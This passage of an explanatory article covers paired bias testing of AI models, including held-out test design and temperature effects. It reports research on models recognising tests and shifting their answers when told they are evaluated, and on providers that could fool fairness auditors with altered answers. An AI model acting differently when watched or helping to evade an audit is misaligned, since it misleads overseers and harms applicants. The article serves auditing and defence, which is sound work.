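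This slowed the growth of bias but didn't prevent it. A simpler remedy, which matched the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse in open-ended answers. When a white person and a Black person asked the resulting model how to save money, it gave both general budgeting advice, but it also directed the Black person to Black-led institutions and included motivational statistics about Black savers. A test that recorded only a choice of A or B would not have detected this difference.

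Demir and colleagues also tested whether the model would still treat groups differently where it should. They trained on all kinds of prompts but applied their remedy only to the pairs that needed equivalent answers. On prompts where demographics mattered, AI judges rated the model's open-ended answers about as highly as before training, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ratings. But on multiple-choice questions where the right answer does distinguish between groups, the remedy led to fewer correct answers than ordinary training. It also made no difference to the average gap between groups on the yes-or-no decisions in DiscrimEval. The model seems to have partly learned to tell relevant differences from irrelevant ones, at least in the kind of open-ended writing it practised.

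### Telling a general repair from a fitted one

The useful tests are those that differ from the training in a known way. Suppose a developer trains a loan model on name swaps. These invented results show what a tester might find, in the share of verdicts that change:

| Loan model | Names from training, new files | New names | College changed, name removed | Debts doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 6% | 5% | 60% |
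| Always denies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted repair | 1% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Repair that dulls the model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| General repair | 1% | 1% | 1% | 60% |

The first column doesn't distinguish between the altered models, even though the files are new. Testing with new names identifies the fitted repair. A repair could also pass with new names but fail when the college is the only sign of race, just as training on one kind of cue carried over only partly to others. Doubling the debts identifies the two models that pass because they respond too little.

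Researchers often describe a test as "held-out" if it uses new cases, even when the edit is the same as in training. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating whether the cases or the kinds of cue are new, and also testing correct cues and new positions. Risse and Böhme's procedure is stricter and suits any set of edits. The developer leaves one kind of edit out of training, tests on that kind, and repeats this for every kind. For models that write advice, the tester should also change the answer format, because Demir and colleagues found failures in open-ended responses that multiple-choice questions had missed.

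Even a well-chosen test stops being held-out once developers use its failures to improve the model. Basu and Chakraborty found five pairs on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 still flipped under fixed rules, then revised the instructions for filling in the forms. The number of flips fell by one, to four in 300 pairs. Only new pairs could show whether the revision had solved a general problem or fixed one case.

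## Can the result be shaped by how the test is run?

The same model can get very different flip rates depending on how the test is run. The model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The tester can also choose settings and cases that produce few flips. And the company that runs the model can give an auditor different answers than it gives customers.

### Can models recognise a test?

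Paired cases often look artificial because they tend to be short and tidy, with a conspicuous name and a request for a one-word verdict. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 746 transcripts and twelve models, most of them newer.

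Both teams measured the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The best model in 2025 scored 0.83. In the newer experiment, scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The transcripts included 11 from DiscrimEval, but Li and colleagues give no separate score for them, so it is unclear how well models recognise bias tests. They also regard the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked.

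Models sometimes bring up testing unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness in two models. If the models had been hiding a bias toward their own survival, this should have raised the measured bias, but it didn't.

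*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that recognising a test can change a model's answers. The researchers asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number or, in the other version, below it. The true number of spots is the same either way, but most models favoured estimates that led to the donation. When the researchers began the prompt by saying that it was part of a model evaluation, this bias shrank greatly in almost all the models they retested, and it nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7.

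The added sentence may have worked as a warning to be careful, much like an instruction to be fair. Without it, most models rarely mentioned a test, and they were biased anyway. The experiment therefore shows the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model only suspecting one.

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied something closer to demographic bias. They had six models continue prompts about people with attributes such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompts mentioned gender or contained instructions typical of a test, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss point out that this shift doesn't require awareness of being tested, because models may have learned which answers usually follow such prompts. Some of their prompts also asked for a "gendered pronoun", which changes the question.

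There seems to be no published study of whether a model's flip rate on matched demographic cases changes when the model recognises that it is being tested. The possibility that it does is a good reason to make tests more realistic, but a low flip rate on an artificial test isn't evidence of a hidden bias.

Researchers who test human employers have a similar worry. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites evidence that employers discriminate less when they detect an audit. The researchers sent four résumés to each advertisement, but never more than one a day. A model that gets each file in a separate session can't notice that two are nearly identical, so only the style of a single file can reveal the test to the model, although the company that runs it can see both files.

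### Temperature and voting

Testers often set the temperature to 0 or take the majority verdict of several runs to reduce chance flips. Both choices can also hide or exaggerate a real effect. The table gives the expected flip rate for three invented loan files. The name has no effect in the first file and changes the chance of approval by 20 percentage points in each of the other two.

| Chance of approval under each name | One run each | Majority of five runs | Always the likelier verdict |
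|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 42% | 27% | 0% |
| 90% and 70% | 34% | 17% | 0% |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 57% | 100% |

The last column shows roughly what happens at a temperature of 0. The second file no longer flips, although in a single ordinary run the applicant would still be 20 percentage points less likely to get the loan under one of the names. In the third file, the same gap produces a flip every time.

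Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make a model give the same answer every time. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this on clinical tasks, three of the four models they ran on their own machines gave the same answer on every run, but a model hosted by a company still varied. Majority voting over five runs reduced their main model's disagreement between runs by 39%. A lender that uses one run per applicant at ordinary temperature should test single runs at that temperature, repeating them many times for each file to estimate the chance of approval under each name.

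### Forced choices, easy cases and faint cues

The answers a tester allows can create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, nine models compared résumés from equally qualified candidates. When the models had to choose one, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. The selection ratio in that test was 0.39, meaning one group was selected at 0.39 times the rate of an Anglo comparison group, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time.

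The researchers call the 0.39 spurious, but allowing ties can hide a slight preference. If the real decision is a forced choice, as when an employer has one vacancy, the test should force a choice too and show each pair in both orders. A yes-or-no question has a similar problem when the right answer is "not enough information", because the model has to answer yes or no and a small change in wording may decide which.

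The choice of cases matters at least as much. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on 15 pairs of emergency scenarios, in two languages. Six pairs showed almost no bias in any model, and all six described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, which is urgent whoever is involved. The other nine pairs produced all of the measured bias.

Suppose a loan model never flips on clear cases but flips on 20% of borderline ones. Out of 1,000 file pairs, a tester could get either of these results:

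| Clear pairs | Borderline pairs | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 20 | 2% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 10% |

Both figures are correct, but a lender needs the one whose mix of cases matches its own applicants. Reporting clear and borderline cases separately would let each lender work out its own figure. Some sets of cases produce no differences in verdicts to measure. In *Beyond the Name*, for example, most models shortlisted every candidate when they judged the résumés one at a time.

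A tester can also keep the flip rate low by making the edit hard to notice. The résumés in *Beyond the Name* hinted at the candidate's background at three levels of strength. Every model identified the background every time from the most explicit hints, but only 8.6% to 69.0% of the time from the faintest, depending on the model. If a model misses the hint, its unchanged verdict is little evidence of how it treats people whose background is obvious.

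### Reporting only some results

In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) put standard bias questions to 13 models in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how they presented the answer options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. One measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the fairest score. On questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash averaged 0.122 over repeated runs in one format and −0.002 in another. A company could publish the second score and a critic the first without either misreporting the results.

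Tang and colleagues report that format explained a median of 55% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that format had a large effect, because they calculated the share separately for each model and set of questions, which left repeated runs as the only other source of variation. If those runs barely differ, even a tiny effect of format will explain nearly all the variation. The GLM scores are better evidence of how much the choice of format can matter.

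Selective reporting can also make a fair model look biased. A critic who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one to publish.

### Different answers for the auditor

The loan model at the start had 12 flips in 200 pairs. If its provider knew which files the auditor would send, the provider could store them and return the same verdict for both files in each pair. Only 12 of the 400 answers would have to change. Unlike training a model to pass, this would leave the model itself unchanged, and real applicants would get the same treatment as before.

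*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one way to query the system can't detect that a provider has altered its answers if the altered answers meet the fairness threshold. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a provider that passes an audit, then switches to a model that gives the same answers on the audited cases but may be unfair on others.

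An auditor might hope to catch false answers by knowing what honest ones look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, show why public knowledge isn't enough. Let $F$ be the set of models that would pass the fairness test, and $H$ the set that the auditor would find believable, perhaps because their answers fit a public dataset. A provider that knows both sets can answer as if it were running any model in

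$$F\cap H$$

and will seem both fair and honest. Such a model must exist, because otherwise the auditor would already know that no believable model was fair and wouldn't need an audit.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then let the auditor keep a private set of cases with known correct answers and become suspicious if the provider got too many wrong. In experiments with employment records and photographs, the provider could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the number of audit cases grew to 5,000, the gap it could hide shrank to zero only on the easy task of telling whether someone was smiling. Honest models also make many mistakes on harder tasks, so altered answers are harder to notice.

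Known answers would probably help even less in a paired test. Since both files in a pair deserve the same verdict, every flip on a yes-or-no question includes one right answer and one wrong one. A provider that removes the flip by changing one of the two answers at random is as likely to correct a mistake as to make one, so its error rate stays the same on average.

These results show what a dishonest provider could do, but there is much less evidence about real providers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention errors in data that Meta gave to researchers, and criticism that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study, but neither proves an intention to deceive.

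Explanations are also easy to fake. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them their shoes are wrong. For any single verdict, software can generate a rule that uses only permitted features and gives the same verdict. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation cannot expose the lie. Comparing two people who have the same shoes but get different outcomes can expose it, provided the decision isn't random.

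Finding such a pair may take many attempts. If the flip rate is $q$, the number of random pairs needed for a 99% chance of at least one flip is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-q)}$$

In a test on German credit records, changing four sensitive features together flipped 4.25% of verdicts. At that rate, an auditor would need about 107 pairs for a 99% chance of seeing at least one flip. Changing only the feature for sex and status flipped 0.27%, which would require about 1,700 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, 160 and 2,555, because theirs are for a 99.9% chance. They also note that a provider could limit how many queries a user sends, or block the user.

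### Defences and what they cost

Keeping the test cases unpublished stops a provider from preparing answers in advance, but it also stops other researchers from checking the cases, and the secrecy ends when the auditor sends them to the provider. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes having the provider answer a much larger set of cases and using cryptography to let the auditor read some of the answers without revealing which. The provider could still falsify answers across the whole set, but this would be harder. Passing would also be weak evidence of how the model handles cases unlike those in the set.

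Cases from real use are harder to recognise as tests and include a realistic mix of clear and borderline decisions. But they contain private information, and changing one person's details consistently throughout a long file takes work. Spacing out the queries makes the pairs harder to spot but slows the audit. Several auditors could share the queries, though *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that a dishonest auditor could distort the combined result.

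To prevent selective reporting, testers can register their plan before they start, including the edits, cases, answer formats, temperature and number of runs. This gives them less freedom to follow up surprises, because they would have to report those analyses as exploratory. They can also include checks that make a low result more convincing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pavlopoulos with 30,384 evaluations, which found almost no effect of gender or race on paired résumés in its main conditions. The study included positive controls (edits that should change the result) and equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is smaller than a chosen limit. It also varied the prompts, and found small effects with some combinations of model and context.

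Access to logs lets an auditor compare the answers given during the audit with those given to real applicants. Repeated checks could also catch a provider that changes its model after the audit. But sharing logs reduces privacy and commercial secrecy, and the auditor still has to trust that the logs are complete. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that chooses its own sample can make it look both representative and fair even when the full data fail the fairness test. It recommends giving auditors access to the full data and using large samples, which make manipulation easier to detect.

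### Paired tests as legal evidence

Paired tests of human decisions are already used in law. Le Merrer and Trédan describe associations that send people who differ only in a feature such as skin colour to the same club. If the bouncer treats them differently, the association can use the result to build a case for prosecution.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates a different test, the 80 percent rule. Under this rule, it is a sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The rule compares groups and doesn't require matched pairs, so the two tests can give different results. The loan model approved 139 files under the original names and 133 under the new ones, a ratio of 0.96, so it would pass the 80 percent rule even though 6% of its verdicts flipped. A model with no flips could fail the rule if one group's applicants had much lower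 incomes.

An association that used a paired test against an AI lender would need more than one conflicting pair, because a single flip could be due to chance. It would also need to show that the model it tested was the one that judged real applicants.
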